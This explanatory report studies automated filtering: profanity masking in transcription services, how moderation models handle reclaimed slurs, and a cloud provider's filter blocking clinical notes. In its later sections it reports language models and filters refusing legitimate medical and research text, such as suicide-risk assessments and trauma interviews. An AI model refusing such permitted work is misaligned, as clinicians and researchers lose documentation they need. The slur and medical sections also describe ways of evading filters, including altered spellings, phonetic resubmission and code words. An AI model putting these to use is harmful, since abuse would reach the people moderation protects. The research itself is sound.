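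| Service | Default | Effect on the word | Can the customer switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL Voice | On | Asterisks | No |
| Microsoft Azure Speech | On | Asterisks, or deletion if chosen | Yes, but Microsoft may still withhold words |
| YouTube captions | On | `[ __ ]` | Yes, the channel owner can |
| Amazon Web Services | On for racially sensitive terms only | Mask, deletion or tag for words the customer lists | Yes, but only through support for racially sensitive terms |
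| Google Cloud | Off | First letter, then asterisks | Yes |
| AssemblyAI streaming | Off | First letter, then one asterisk per remaining letter | Yes |
| Deepgram | Off | Asterisks | Yes |
| Speechmatics | Tag | None | No need, the word stays |

Two services with the same setting can return different data. Azure Speech produces several versions of a transcript and masks swear words in the formatted display text, but not in the lexical form, which is the plain sequence of recognised words. A company can therefore show staff the masked text and give a sentiment model the unmasked version. Microsoft's *Use the fast transcription API with Azure Speech* describes a faster service that omits the lexical form, which limits this option, though customers can choose tags instead of masking. In Deepgram's sample output, the list of individual words has the same asterisks as the full transcript.

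Customers who are allowed to turn masking off can also find it hard to do so. In *Changing ProfanityFilter Settings in Disconnected Azure Speech Containers* (May 2026), tomoe asked how to stop the masking in a copy of Azure Speech that runs offline. The software sending the requests was difficult to change, so tomoe had tried to set the option on the speech server. A Microsoft moderator replied that the server ignores the option when it is set there. Masking stays on unless each request specifies unmasked text.

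Amazon's filter matches only exact words, so a customer who lists "fuck" must also list "fucking" and "fucked" to catch them.

Some products have replaced swear words with other words, which is harder to notice than a mask because nothing marks the change. Deepgram's filter substituted similar-sounding words until December 2024, according to the company's *Enhanced Profanity Filtering System* (2024). In Bailey's test of captioning and voice software around 2023, the dictation program Dragon Home wrote "flock" for "fuck" and "cut" for "cunt".

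### Ordinary words behind the asterisks

A word can be obscene in one language and ordinary in another. In *Azure AI Speech content filter*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Julian reported that the service kept masking the German word "dick", which means "thick" or "fat", even though he had set the language to German. Most likely, the list for German speech included an English entry, although Microsoft's documentation does not explain how the company builds its lists. Julian wrote that the missing words might carry relevant context and that the problem could stop him from using the service in a finished product.

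Turning the filter off would bring back "dick", but also every real German swear word. A customer who wants to mask only the swear words needs a list they can edit. Amazon's customers write their own, but Speechmatics' customers cannot change theirs, according to the company's *Word Tagging*.

Separate lists for each language would not completely solve the problem, because people switch languages mid-conversation. Deepgram extended its filter to all its multilingual models in May 2026 (*Profanity Filtering Now Supported for All Multilingual Models*, 2026). In a call that mixes German and English, any such filter has to distinguish the English swear word "dick" from the German word "dick", which means "thick" or "fat".

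Masks can also cover more than the swear word. DeepL warns that its filter sometimes masks the words next to it, especially in Japanese, Chinese and Thai, which do not put spaces between words. The filter cannot always detect where the swear word starts and ends, so an ordinary word can disappear from both the transcript and its translation.

### Why masking makes sense when software mishears

Providers have good reason to mask swear words in transcripts even when nobody objects to swearing, because the speaker may not have said them. YouTube gives this as its reason for masking them by default.

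Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022), in *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, studied just over 7,000 videos from popular children's channels, including Sesame Street. They compared YouTube's captions with transcripts from Amazon's service and searched both for 1,301 words unsuitable for children. Many of these words can be harmless, such as "ho" in a Christmas video, so they also picked out 16 that are clearly inappropriate. Nearly one video in ten had at least one of the 16 in one of its two transcripts.

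Two people then listened to 100 of the passages transcribed with "shit", "fuck", "crap", "rape" or "ass". None of these words was in the audio. The software had turned "craft ideas" into "crap ideas", a "beach towel" into a "bitch towel" and "strong and brave" into "strong and rape". Background music, songs, small children's speech and non-native accents all seemed to contribute to these errors.

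Amazon's transcripts contain most of the occurrences of the 16 words. The paper's counts by channel add up to 813 for Amazon and 57 for YouTube. YouTube's masking may explain part of this gap, since YouTube began replacing such words in captions in 2020, before the study.

A provider cannot catch all the false swear words by discarding those its software is unsure about, because Amazon's system gave many of them high confidence scores. Ramesh and colleagues also tried to repair the errors with language models, which chose the most likely word from a set of words that looked or sounded similar. The best combination restored the right word in 25% of the Amazon errors and 28% of the YouTube errors. Today's models would probably do better.

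Speech recognition has improved too, but not enough to remove the risk. The systems in *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) got between 0.8% and 2.5% of words wrong in normal speech. Whisper, a widely used open model, still writes sentences for recordings that contain no speech, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026). In December 2024, a church that streams its services reported profanity "popping out of nowhere" in Zoom's live captions (adminhuuc, *AI Closed Captioning*, 2024). A Zoom employee recommended the profanity filter, which is sensible for a church because nobody can correct a live caption before the congregation reads it.

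Masking swear words would be worse advice for a complaints line than for a children's programme, because most swear words in a complaints transcript are real. Cachola and colleagues cite estimates that swear words make up 0.5% to 0.7% of everyday conversation, or 50 to 70 words in every 10,000. If a recogniser got 1% of words wrong and one in a hundred of those errors produced a false swear word, it would add one false swear word per 10,000 words. Every mask would cover a mistake in a children's programme where nobody swears, but only about one in 50 to 70 would in everyday conversation. The others would hide what someone actually said.

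Masking a misheard word doesn't correct it either. A viewer who reads "`[ __ ]` towel" doesn't learn that it was a beach towel, and may conclude that the presenter swore. DeepL tells its users that asterisks do not prove anyone said something inappropriate.

### The objection from deaf viewers

Hearing viewers can ignore a bad caption and listen to the speaker, but many deaf viewers have only the caption. In May 2021, Instagram introduced automatic captions for Stories, its short-lived posts. The Limping Chicken (2021), a deaf news site, reported that the feature replaced swear words with "$@#%&" and put a bleep over the audio. Charlotte Hyde, a deaf accessibility advocate, objected that "you can only swear if you don't make your story accessible."

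Facebook, which owned Instagram, defended the feature on different grounds from YouTube's. It wanted to protect people from offensive language and said that users could restore a word by editing the caption. Only creators who added captions had to do this extra work, so the easiest way to keep a swear word in the video was to leave the captions off.

YouTube's default masking of swear words in captions had already caused an outcry the previous September. The audio is unchanged, so caption readers see a blank where hearing viewers hear the word. The YouTuber Rikki Poynter called this infantilising, especially for deaf adults. In the podcast episode *Why you should never censor audible profanity in captions/subtitles*, Ahmed Khalifa accepted that channel owners can change the setting but argued that the default sets a dangerous precedent.

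The blank can also change what a caption means. Bailey points out that "This is `******` up" could be "fucked up", which he takes to mean disturbing, or "cocked up", meaning ruined. Both words have six letters, so even a mask of the right length doesn't show which one was said. Keeping the first letter would distinguish these two, but not "shit" and "slut", which both become `s***`.

Mishearing complicates the argument because deaf viewers are also the least able to notice a false swear word. If a caption has a teacher saying "crap" instead of "craft", a hearing viewer will notice the error at once, but a deaf viewer may think less of the teacher. For recorded video, the best solution is for someone to check the captions, as YouTube asks creators to do. Many creators won't, and then either default, masking or showing swear words, will mislead some viewers.

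A reader's comment under the Limping Chicken article suggested letting each viewer decide whether to see the swearing. This seems better than one setting for everyone. It requires the platform to keep the original word and hide it only for viewers who ask. This would not fix misheard words, but it would end the inequality that Hyde and Poynter complained about.

### A complaint call after filtering

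In many call centres, software reads the transcript before any person does. Suppose a customer says: "This is the third fucking time I've called. Your engineer fucked up the wiring and then told me to piss off." If all three swear words are on the filter's list, the next system receives one of these versions:

| Setting | What a summariser or sentiment model receives |
|---|---|
| First letter kept | This is the third `f******` time I've called. Your engineer `f*****` up the wiring and then told me to `p***` off. |
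| Three asterisks | This is the third `***` time I've called. Your engineer `***` up the wiring and then told me to `***` off. |
| Deletion | This is the third time I've called. Your engineer up the wiring and then told me to off. |
| Tag | The customer's exact words, with three of them marked as profanity |

The first swear word only adds force. Deleting it leaves a normal sentence but makes the customer seem calmer. The second is part of the complaint, because it means the engineer did the work badly. A reader could guess this from asterisks, but if the word is deleted, "Your engineer up the wiring" could also have been "put up" or "ripped up". The third is the evidence that an employee was rude. If a summariser skips the garbled ending, the manager who reads the summary won't learn about the rudeness.

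Microsoft says that masking lets customers "keep the original sentiment" of the text. That is plausible when a strong language model processes the transcript, which still shows that someone swore and that this was the third call. It is less plausible when swear words are deleted, because Cachola and colleagues found that deletion softens negative messages. Their raters never saw masked tweets, so the study didn't measure how much of the tone a visible mask preserves. Little research seems to have measured how current language models handle masked calls.

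The loss also depends on how finely the software divides the call. *A Deep Learning System for Sentiment Analysis of Service Calls* (2020) describes a system that splits each call into 69 utterances on average, with a median length of 2.9 seconds, and scores them from an automatic transcript. Recognition errors tended not to change the sentiment of a whole call, but they did affect the scores of single utterances. Masking probably has a similar effect. One masked word matters little in a ten-minute call, but it could hide the moment when the customer lost patience.

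Leaving swear words unmasked doesn't guarantee that software will use them well. In *On the Challenges of Detecting Rude Conversational Behaviour* (2017), the transcripts were unmasked, but an older sentiment tool rated fewer than half of those with offensive or inappropriate content as negative. A company using a tool like that would lose little by masking, because the tool already misses much of the anger.

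Newer language models recognise swear words but may tone them down in what they write. *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* (2025) describes using language models to clean up or explain toxic comments and hateful memes before classification. The models censored or paraphrased the words that the classifier needed, but included the explicit words when the researchers also asked for a separate list of "triggers". A call centre could similarly ask its summariser to quote the customer's strongest words exactly, if the speech service has left them in the transcript.

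## Moderating reclaimed slurs

Readers can usually tell why someone swore if they see the whole sentence, but a slur can stay ambiguous even then because its meaning also depends on who wrote it and for whom. If two Black friends greet each other with the n-word and a racist stranger sends one of them the same greeting as an insult, a filter that reads only the text gets the same input both times.

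### What a filter would need to know

The speaker's group membership matters more for some reclaimed slurs than for others. In what the philosopher Robin Jeshion calls pride reclamation, a group turns a slur into an acceptable name for itself, as with "queer". In insular reclamation, members use the word among themselves to express camaraderie, but it remains unacceptable as a name for the group. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, give the n-word as an example.

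Even if a filter could identify an author as Black, it would still be unclear which rule to apply. Chance and Chang (2025), in *Re-imagining Virtual Communities*, surveyed 12 Black social media users in their twenties. Ten said that outsiders should never use the n-word and eleven that members should be free to, but five did not use it themselves. They disagreed about whether the word belongs to African Americans or to everyone of African descent, and about whether members should say it in front of outsiders. One wrote that it "should only be used by and in the company of Black folks". Authors can't follow that rule on a public network, where they don't choose their readers. The sample is too small to represent a population, but it shows that members don't all share one rule.

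Members of the targeted group can also use a slur to hurt each other, and outsiders can repeat one to report abuse. Norms about these words also change over time. Chance and colleagues describe how casual use of "fag" was accepted as entertainment in the early 2000s but later became a scandal, while "bitch" has appeared in restaurant names and on a lip balm. A classifier that is never retrained continues to reflect the norms of the people who labelled its training examples.

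### Earlier evidence from Twitter

Twitter's own researchers found the problem in a system the company was using. In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022) audited a model that scored English tweets for "marginal abuse", meaning abuse too mild to break Twitter's rules. Twitter left high-scoring tweets up but stopped recommending them to people who didn't follow the author, so wrongly flagged tweets reached fewer readers.

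The team compared the model's flags with human labels and trained a second, simpler model to predict the false positives from single words. The 350 most predictive words, out of 6,313, included the n-word, "bitch", "slut" and "whore", as well as "gay", "lesbian" and "queer". One cause of the false positives was that abuse is rare, so Twitter collected many of its training examples from tweets that its existing model already scored as abusive. Harmless tweets containing these words were therefore rarer in the training data than on Twitter.

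To correct this, the team added about 46,000 randomly chosen tweets containing the affected words. The gap between the best-handled and worst-handled words narrowed from 0.317 to 0.264, on a measure where 0 means no gap. But the model got worse on some words, and the team could not find out why. The model received each tweet without its author or the surrounding conversation, so extra examples could only teach it how people usually use a word.

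Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, tested how an author's identity affects whether people judge a text containing a slur as harmful. They took 109 tweets in which non-binary authors had used a slur without apparent hostility, and swapped eight slurs into each. Six gender-queer annotators shared the rating, judging each text once as if the author belonged to the group the slur targets and once as if the author did not. They rated 15.5% of the texts harmful if written by a member of the group and 82.4% harmful if written by an outsider.

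Part of that gap comes from the definition given to annotators, which counted most kinds of harm, including pejorative use of a slur, only if an outsider was responsible. The annotators could still disagree about individual texts, but the definition largely ensured that identity would affect their judgments.

In 464 of the texts, the wording showed that the author belonged to the group the slur targets, for instance by saying "some of us". Only about 15 of these texts seem to have been harmful, because every recall figure reported for the models on them is a multiple of one fifteenth. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 caught 14 of the 15, but only about 5% of the texts it flagged were harmful, so it must have flagged more than half of the harmless ones. No model reached an F1 score above 0.24 on these texts, although F1 would be low for almost any filter when so few texts are harmful.

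Telling the language models that the author was a member helped only a little. Adding four worked examples with explanations helped more. On all texts treated as written by members, precision rose from 0.18 to 0.31 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.19 to 0.40 for Meta's LLaMA 2, so most of their flags were still wrong.

### Members of the group disagree too

A filter can only be as accurate as the labels that define a correct answer. For *IYKYK*, Chance and colleagues asked members of the affected communities for those labels. They chose 300 posts, mostly tweets and texts from existing hate speech datasets, 100 each for the n-word, "fag" and "bitch" (including common variants). Six people annotated the n-word posts, six the "fag" posts and nine the "bitch" posts, though one passage of the paper swaps the last two numbers.

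The table shows how much they agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, but it works with more than two judges. Values of 0.80 and above count as high.

| Question about the post | "fag" | "bitch" | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the slur reclaimed, if the author is a member? | 0.10 | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Is the slur derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
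| Should a filter report the post, if the author is a member? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Should a filter report the post, if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

All annotators agreed on whether a slur was reclaimed in only 11% to 13% of posts. For the n-word, their agreement was no better than chance.

The last value in the table may be misleading. Alpha can fall to zero even when nearly everyone gives the same answer, because the answers vary so little. Most annotators probably wanted a filter to report outsiders who use the n-word, which would produce this result.

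The annotators disagreed partly because they saw only the text, without a profile picture or the post being answered. One tweet mocked women for wanting "a lemonade moment", which one annotator took as a reference to Beyoncé and another as nonsense. In some posts, "bitch" meant a dog or "fag" meant a cigarette. Chance and colleagues interviewed seven annotators and concluded that personal history also plays a part, so more context would probably reduce the disagreement but not end it.

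For each post, the team then measured the distance between the share of annotators who would report it and Perspective API's score for attacks on identity. On n-word posts, the average distance was 0.42 if annotators assumed a Black author and 0.14 if they assumed an outsider. Perspective gave every one of these posts at least 0.40, including a paraphrase of lyrics by the rapper Noname. In effect, it scored all of them as if outsiders had written them. For "bitch", its scores were slightly closer to annotators' judgments when they assumed a group member (0.18) than when they assumed an outsider (0.22). For "fag", there was almost no difference.

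### Nine systems on the same posts

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) used these 300 posts to test possible successors to Perspective. They compared four moderation systems and four general-purpose language models, with Perspective as a baseline. The systems return different kinds of output, so the researchers converted each result to one of two labels, "reclaimed" or "derogatory".

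| System | Output in the audit | Counted as "derogatory" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, WildLlama | A label and a written reason | The label |
| OpenAI's moderation service | A label and a written reason | The label |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | Probability that the post breaks a written policy | Above 0.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Safe or unsafe, with a category of harm | Unsafe |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | Whether a request is harmful | Harmful |
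| Perspective API | Score for attacks on identity | Above 0.7 |

The models' agreement with the annotators' majority label was poor for all three slurs, with kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for "bitch" and lowest for the n-word, where only Llama 3.1 scored above zero, at 0.04.

About 59% of the posts count as reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service beat that, and only when given extra instructions. WildGuard did worst, with an accuracy of 37%, because it flagged every reclaimed post as well as nearly every derogatory one.

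Results varied more between individual systems than between general and specialised models, although Chance and Chang had expected the general models to do better. Whether a post containing a reclaimed slur stays up may therefore depend on which supplier the platform uses. Llama Guard's written policy prohibits text that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of characteristics such as race. Friendly use of a slur between members of the group it targets does neither, yet Llama Guard flagged reclaimed uses of "fag" and the n-word at high rates, almost always as hate.

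### Weaknesses in the comparison

WildGuard's developers built it to check conversations with a language model, but the audit had it judge standalone social media posts as if they were requests. The result is therefore limited evidence of how WildGuard performs in its intended use. A platform that used it on posts would still have the problem the audit found, but a chatbot company can't conclude that it flags every slur used in a friendly way in a user's prompt.

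For Llama Guard, counting "unsafe" as "derogatory" is easier to defend. An unsafe verdict could be about something other than the slur, such as violence, but the categories show this was rare.

The audit attributes labels and reasons to OpenAI's moderation service, but according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the moderation model returns only flags and scores, so it could not have written them. They probably came from a chat model running alongside it, since Chance and Chang mention an "integrated configuration" and OpenAI lets developers request moderation scores together with a chat model's answer. Chance and Chang also describe the service and GPT-4o as sharing a base model, so the audit may largely have tested the same model twice. The two gave similar results on several tests, but not on all. With extra instructions, for instance, GPT-4o got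 better at naming the context in which a post used "bitch", such as sarcasm or a quotation, while the service got worse.

The moderation model's numerical scores don't have this problem, but they also seem inaccurate. Many reclaimed posts received high scores for hate or harassment, while many derogatory posts containing "bitch" scored close to zero for hate.

A more basic problem is that the standard of comparison may be unreliable. If members agree only at chance level on whether an n-word post is reclaimed, a majority vote among six of them is partly random, and even a system that read context perfectly would match it poorly. The low kappa for the n-word therefore isn't enough to show that the systems understand Black users worst. A fairer benchmark would be how well one annotator predicts the majority of the others, which the audit does not report. Perspective's scores are stronger evidence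 of a problem specific to the n-word, because they were far from what annotators wanted for Black authors and close to what annotators wanted for outsiders.

When annotators labelled posts for reclaimed use, they also assumed that a member wrote every post, but the basic prompt didn't mention this assumption to the models. When the same annotators judged whether a slur was derogatory without assuming anything about the author, 58.5% of their answers were yes. The audit counts only about 41% of the posts as derogatory. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one counts answers and the other majority votes, but they suggest that a model could be marked wrong for a reading that many annotators shared.

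### Explaining reclaimed use to the model

If a filter follows a written policy, the obvious remedy is to add a sentence about reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang also tested this, adding a statement to ShieldGemma's hate speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. ShieldGemma's F1 score for finding reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest improvement in the audit.

Most of that improvement came from flagging fewer posts overall, not from better distinguishing reclaimed posts from derogatory ones. ShieldGemma's probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Subtracting the same amount from every score has the same effect as raising the threshold. Letting more posts through raised F1 because most posts in the set were reclaimed and ShieldGemma had flagged too many of them. Always answering "reclaimed"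 would have scored about 0.74, higher than ShieldGemma scored even with the new policy.

The results differ by slur. For the n-word, scores fell almost equally, by 0.15 for reclaimed posts and 0.13 for derogatory ones. For "bitch", they fell more for derogatory posts (0.05) than for reclaimed ones (0.02). Given the overall averages, scores for "fag" almost certainly fell more for reclaimed posts than for derogatory ones, so the added sentence may have helped ShieldGemma distinguish the two uses of that word. An operator who adds such a sentence would probably still miss more real abuse.

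The general models got a longer prompt that defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory" and told them to assume that the author belonged to the community. With this prompt, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 agreed with the annotators more often, while Llama 3.1 and WildLlama agreed less often. The audit didn't test the definitions and the assumption separately, so any improvement could have come from either. Answers about the n-word changed most often, as one would expect if the models had been assuming that the author was an outsider.

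The longer prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The models repeated its vocabulary whichever label they chose. "Reclamatory", for example, became the most characteristic term in their explanations of why an n-word post was derogatory. Without its definitions, they more often cited details of the post, such as laughing emojis or hashtags. An operator who reads such explanations to check a filter could easily mistake a restatement of the policy for evidence that the model applied it.

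Chance and Chang could not steer WildGuard or Llama Guard 3 in this way, and they conclude that systems with visible policies are easier to correct. This is plausible for WildGuard, which returns a verdict without naming a category, but less certain for Llama Guard, because an operator could at least try editing its written policy.

### What newer models might change

The general models in the audit date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the leading models of 2026. Stronger models would probably recognise a Noname lyric or British slang for a cigarette. They may still give too much weight to single words, as Claude Haiku did to "you" in Yue's test, and no model can tell who wrote a five-word post from the post alone.

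OpenAI's moderation model has changed less. OpenAI's June 2026 document still describes the September 2024 version. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that the model may be biased against certain demographic groups, and says it reduced this bias by training on artificial sentences such as "[subject] is selfish", with either a group or an object as the subject. Such sentences teach a model that insulting an object isn't hateful, but they don't cover a group member using a slur for a friend.

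A competition held in early 2026 tested systems built specifically to handle reclaimed slurs. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta et al., 2026) describes 4,983 posts containing LGBTQ+ terms in English, Italian and Spanish, each labelled by five people. Most of the 19 teams adapted small language models to the task, and only four built their systems mainly around generative models, so the competition doesn't show how well the strongest models can do.

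Annotator agreement on reclaimed use varied widely by language, with an alpha of 0.16 in English, 0.30 in Spanish and 0.60 in Italian. Only the Italian and Spanish posts came with the author's profile text, which may have helped annotators judge who was speaking. Some English labels are hard to understand. For example, one post labeled as reclaimed use is from someone who says they use "tranny" only when working on their cars, where it presumably means "transmission".

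### Guessing who the author is

Profile text could also help a filter, and the competition had a separate task for systems that used it. One entry, *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026), combined a model for reclaimed slurs with a model trained to estimate from tweets and profiles how likely an author was to be LGBTQ+.

A platform that did this would be guessing its users' sexual orientation, even for those who have told nobody. Yee and colleagues avoided demographic data in their audit partly because such data can be misused and users may not want a company to infer it. Chance and Chang advise researchers not to infer identity from emojis or dialect, since people outside a group also use them. Abusive users could also add a rainbow flag to their profiles once they learned it made the filter more lenient.

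Without such guesses, the platform faces a real dilemma. Dorn and colleagues' figures can illustrate it. Suppose the same texts arrive from a mixture of members and outsiders:

| Share of authors who are members | Share of texts that are harmful |
|---|---|
| 90% | 22% |
| 50% | 49% |
| 10% | 76% |

One filter setting can't suit every site, because blocking all these texts is usually wrong on a forum for the group but usually right where members are rare. The exact percentages depend on how the annotators defined harm, and a large platform would rarely know its mix of members and non-members.

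Hostile use is also common enough that a platform that allowed slurs whenever they might be friendly would let through abuse aimed at the people it wanted to protect. In the competition's English data, only 147 of 1,711 posts, or about 9%, counted as reclaimed, even though the organisers had searched for words such as "pride" to find more of them. The remaining posts were not all attacks, since that category includes every other use of the words.

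### Altered spellings

Many users change the spelling of reclaimed slurs to get around filters. In their 2025 study, Chance and Chang collected 1,695 tweets containing the n-word, of which 1,018 had an asterisk in place of the "i". They scored each tweet with Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, then switched only that word to the other spelling and scored the tweet again, so any change in the score came from the spelling.

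The asterisk lowered the score for attacks on identity by 0.307 on average. The paper calls this a 30.7% reduction, but the figure is a difference on a scale from 0 to 1. For tweets that originally had the plain spelling, the drop appears to have been 0.462, nearly half the scale. For those that already had the asterisk, it was 0.204. (The paper's wording presents these two numbers as average scores, but their weighted average is exactly 0.307, so they are almost certainly the drops for the two groups.)

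Chance and Chang suspect that tweets with the asterisk came more often from Black users using the word in a friendly way, but they could not check this because they didn't know who wrote the tweets. Altered spellings work equally well for abusive users. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* describes users who kept resending filtered sexual and profane words in phonetic spellings until the filter let them through.

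If an operator adds the altered forms to a word list, friendly users lose their workaround and abusive users look for another. Altered spellings are less likely to get past a language model, but users can switch to code words. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) reports tests in which language models usually recovered misspelled words but often lost the meaning of code words.

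The new spellings also affect later stages of the pipeline. Someone who searches an archive for the n-word will miss most of the tweets in Chance and Chang's collection unless they also search for the spelling with an asterisk. Readers can no longer tell whether the author or a filter put the asterisks in a transcript or post. A filter that matches exact spellings removes the plain forms from training data but keeps the disguised ones. A future model could therefore learn the friendly use of a slur mainly from its disguised form, which would add to the gaps left when training-data filters remove mentions of the same groups.

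### After Perspective API

Platforms that use Perspective need a replacement before the service ends on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher usage limits in February and offers no direct help with moving to another system. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a separate tool. The closure also affects the many researchers who used Perspective's scores to measure toxicity, and Hartmann and colleagues draw lessons from it for such work.

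Someone answering a question about Perspective on Discourse's support forum wrote that customers already use a feature that sorts posts with a language model and can adapt to each community. One user had found Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 inadequate for this and was advised to try a newer version.

Setting separate rules for each community avoids part of the problem, because the operator of a small forum often knows who writes there. A forum for gay men could instruct its filter to allow "fag" between members. If the filter then became more lenient towards every use of the word, as ShieldGemma did, the forum would lose little protection as long as outsiders rarely posted. The same instruction on a newspaper's comment page would let through insults from strangers.

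## Sending medical text through a model provider's filter

A hospital usually knows who wrote a clinical note and why, whereas a social network rarely knows this about a post. But if the hospital sends the note to a language model hosted by another company, that company's filter receives only the text. A suicide risk assessment contains many of the same words as a message from someone planning suicide, and the filter receives no separate information showing that a psychologist wrote the assessment.

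### How Microsoft's filter handles a note

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its cloud service, Azure. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes how the service handles a request:

1. The hospital's software sends a prompt, made up of the note and an instruction such as "summarise this".
2. Classification models grade the prompt for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. In each category, the grade is safe, low, medium or high.
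3. If any grade reaches the threshold for its category, the service returns an error and no answer. The default threshold is medium.
4. Otherwise, the language model answers and the classification models grade the answer too. If it reaches a threshold, the software receives nothing, or only the part that the model had already streamed.

The filter does not apply to audio models such as Whisper, so a psychologist's dictation can get through transcription intact and fail only when a language model is supposed to turn it into a note.

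Microsoft's sample error reads "The response was filtered", even though the prompt caused it, and doesn't identify the passage responsible. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) reports that two Chinese providers rejected prompts containing about 126,000 tokens of ordinary encyclopedia text. The researchers split the prompt and resent the parts, and needed 105 requests to trace one provider's block to individual passages. The same filter let one prompt through twice, then blocked it ten times in a row. A long patient record poses the same problem, because every extra page is another chance to trigger the filter.

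Microsoft's definitions of the grades leave it unclear how the filter should treat clinical notes. Mentions of self-harm in a medical context count as safe, but wishes and "personal experiences about self-harm/suicide" count as medium, which the default threshold blocks. "Patient reports past suicidal ideation" fits both descriptions. Descriptions of rape count as high, so a doctor's record of a rape could be graded safe because it is medical or high because it describes a rape. Microsoft trained and tested the classifiers in eight languages and warns that error rates may differ in others.

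Customers can change some of the settings themselves:

| What the filter blocks | Who can choose this |
|---|---|
| Low, medium and high | Any customer |
| Medium and high (default) | Any customer |
| High only | Any customer |
| Nothing, but it tags the text | Approved customers |
| Nothing, and it is switched off | Approved customers |

Prompts and answers can have different thresholds. A customer can also choose a configuration for a single request, so a hospital could use the most lenient setting only for psychiatric notes. But text rated high severity stays blocked unless Microsoft approves an exemption.

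Few customers can apply for approval to loosen Microsoft's filter. As of June 2026, Microsoft considers only customers that its account teams manage or that belong to an eligible program, and a December 2025 page says customers cannot ask to become managed. Microsoft also monitors prompts for abuse, and customers need a separate approval to change that. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) reports obtaining this second approval for work on clinical notes, which stopped the provider's staff from reviewing prompts. It protects patients' privacy but doesn't loosen the filter.

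### What developers reported

Three developers have described on Microsoft's support forum how the filter affected their products. These individual reports can't show how often notes fail, since developers whose notes go through have little reason to post.

In *Azure OpenAI*, Müller (2025) describes extending a working documentation product for doctors to psychologists and psychiatrists. He had customised the filter and asked for an exemption from the self-harm category, but the service still blocked dictated phrases such as "suicidal thoughts considered / denied" and "no self-injury intentions". Müller wrote that clinicians must document these assessments and that he would have to change providers if the blocks continued.

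A Microsoft moderator replied that the system cannot distinguish a clinical assessment from a real expression of intent. The moderator suggested that clinicians approve each transcript before the model receives it, but approval doesn't change the words that trigger the filter. Another suggestion was to redact those words, which would remove the risk assessment from the note. The moderator also proposed starting each prompt with a label identifying the text as written by an authenticated clinician, but didn't promise that this would work.

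If such a label worked reliably, anyone could type it, including someone looking for suicide methods, so Microsoft has good reason to ask for evidence from outside the text. According to the moderator, Microsoft generally expects verified clinician logins, audit logs and a signed agreement on patient data. This process makes sense for a provider that cannot see who is using its model, but it doesn't help a legitimate developer who isn't allowed to apply.

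*Handling or Disabling Content Filters for Medical Use Case in Agents Service* (Elhanafy, 2025) describes an agent meant to detect mentions of self-harm and call a tool in response. Some runs ended with the status "incomplete" even with the self-harm filter at its most lenient setting. A month later, *Handling Content Filters for generating SOAP Notes for a Medical Use Case* (Elhanafy, 2025) described the same problem in a system that writes consultation notes from transcribed appointments. If the filter gave a patient's words about violence or self-harm a high grade, the run could stop before the note was complete, leaving the doctor with a partial record of an appointment in which the patient disclosed something serious.

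One reply suggested checking the text with a separate classifier first and calling the tool directly. That would solve the detection problem but leave nothing to write the note. An AI-generated reply recommended tagging the text without blocking it, but Microsoft doesn't offer that option for agents.

*Azure OpenAI API* (Bell, 2026) shows how the approval rule affects a small company, though it doesn't mention medicine. Bell's startup processes sensitive data and already used the most lenient setting. Microsoft rejected its application for more control, citing "Unmanaged" as the reason, and said it was not accepting applications for managed status.

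Automated mental health notes can also work at scale. *AI-Powered Documentation for Mental Health Providers* covers about 287,000 notes that therapists at the online therapy company Talkspace submitted with AI help. The weekly rate of generation errors averaged 2% and was below 0.2% in most weeks, though it reached 17% in the worst. Even if a filter had caused every error, it would have blocked very few notes in most weeks.

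### How many records studies lost

Clinical studies show the scale better when they report how many records a hosted model failed to process. *MedAlign* (2023) tested models on 303 instructions that clinicians had written about patients' records. For 44 of them (15%), Azure's filter blocked at least one version of GPT-4 from answering. One typical trigger was "she pushes out the nipple with her tongue", from a description of a baby's difficulty breastfeeding.

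Huang, Socrates and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models*, lost only 3 of 200 emergency department notes (1.5%) to the same company's filter. They left these notes out rather than cut the offending passages and try again, because such language might help show whether a patient had been in prison. Both counts are more than two years old, so they are weak evidence of how often the filter blocks notes today.

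A language model can also refuse text that the filter has let through. In *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* (2025), a model labeled the tone of sentences in patients' notes, and fewer than 1% went unlabeled. About 60% of those were fragments, jargon or irrelevant text, but the model refused others because of their content, such as a sentence about a patient's sexual assault.

Refusals were far more common in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), which used models to analyse interviews with survivors of firearm violence. On average, the models refused 44% of requests. They often refused passages about sexual activity and race, two of the main topics of the original interviews. The refusal rate barely correlated with the study's measures of output quality, so a team that checked only those measures could have missed the problem.

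### How blocked records bias the results

A filter for violence, sex and self-harm blocks records of suicide attempts, assault and abuse, which are often what a study is trying to count. If the filter blocked records at random instead, the study would lose some precision but its averages would stay about right.

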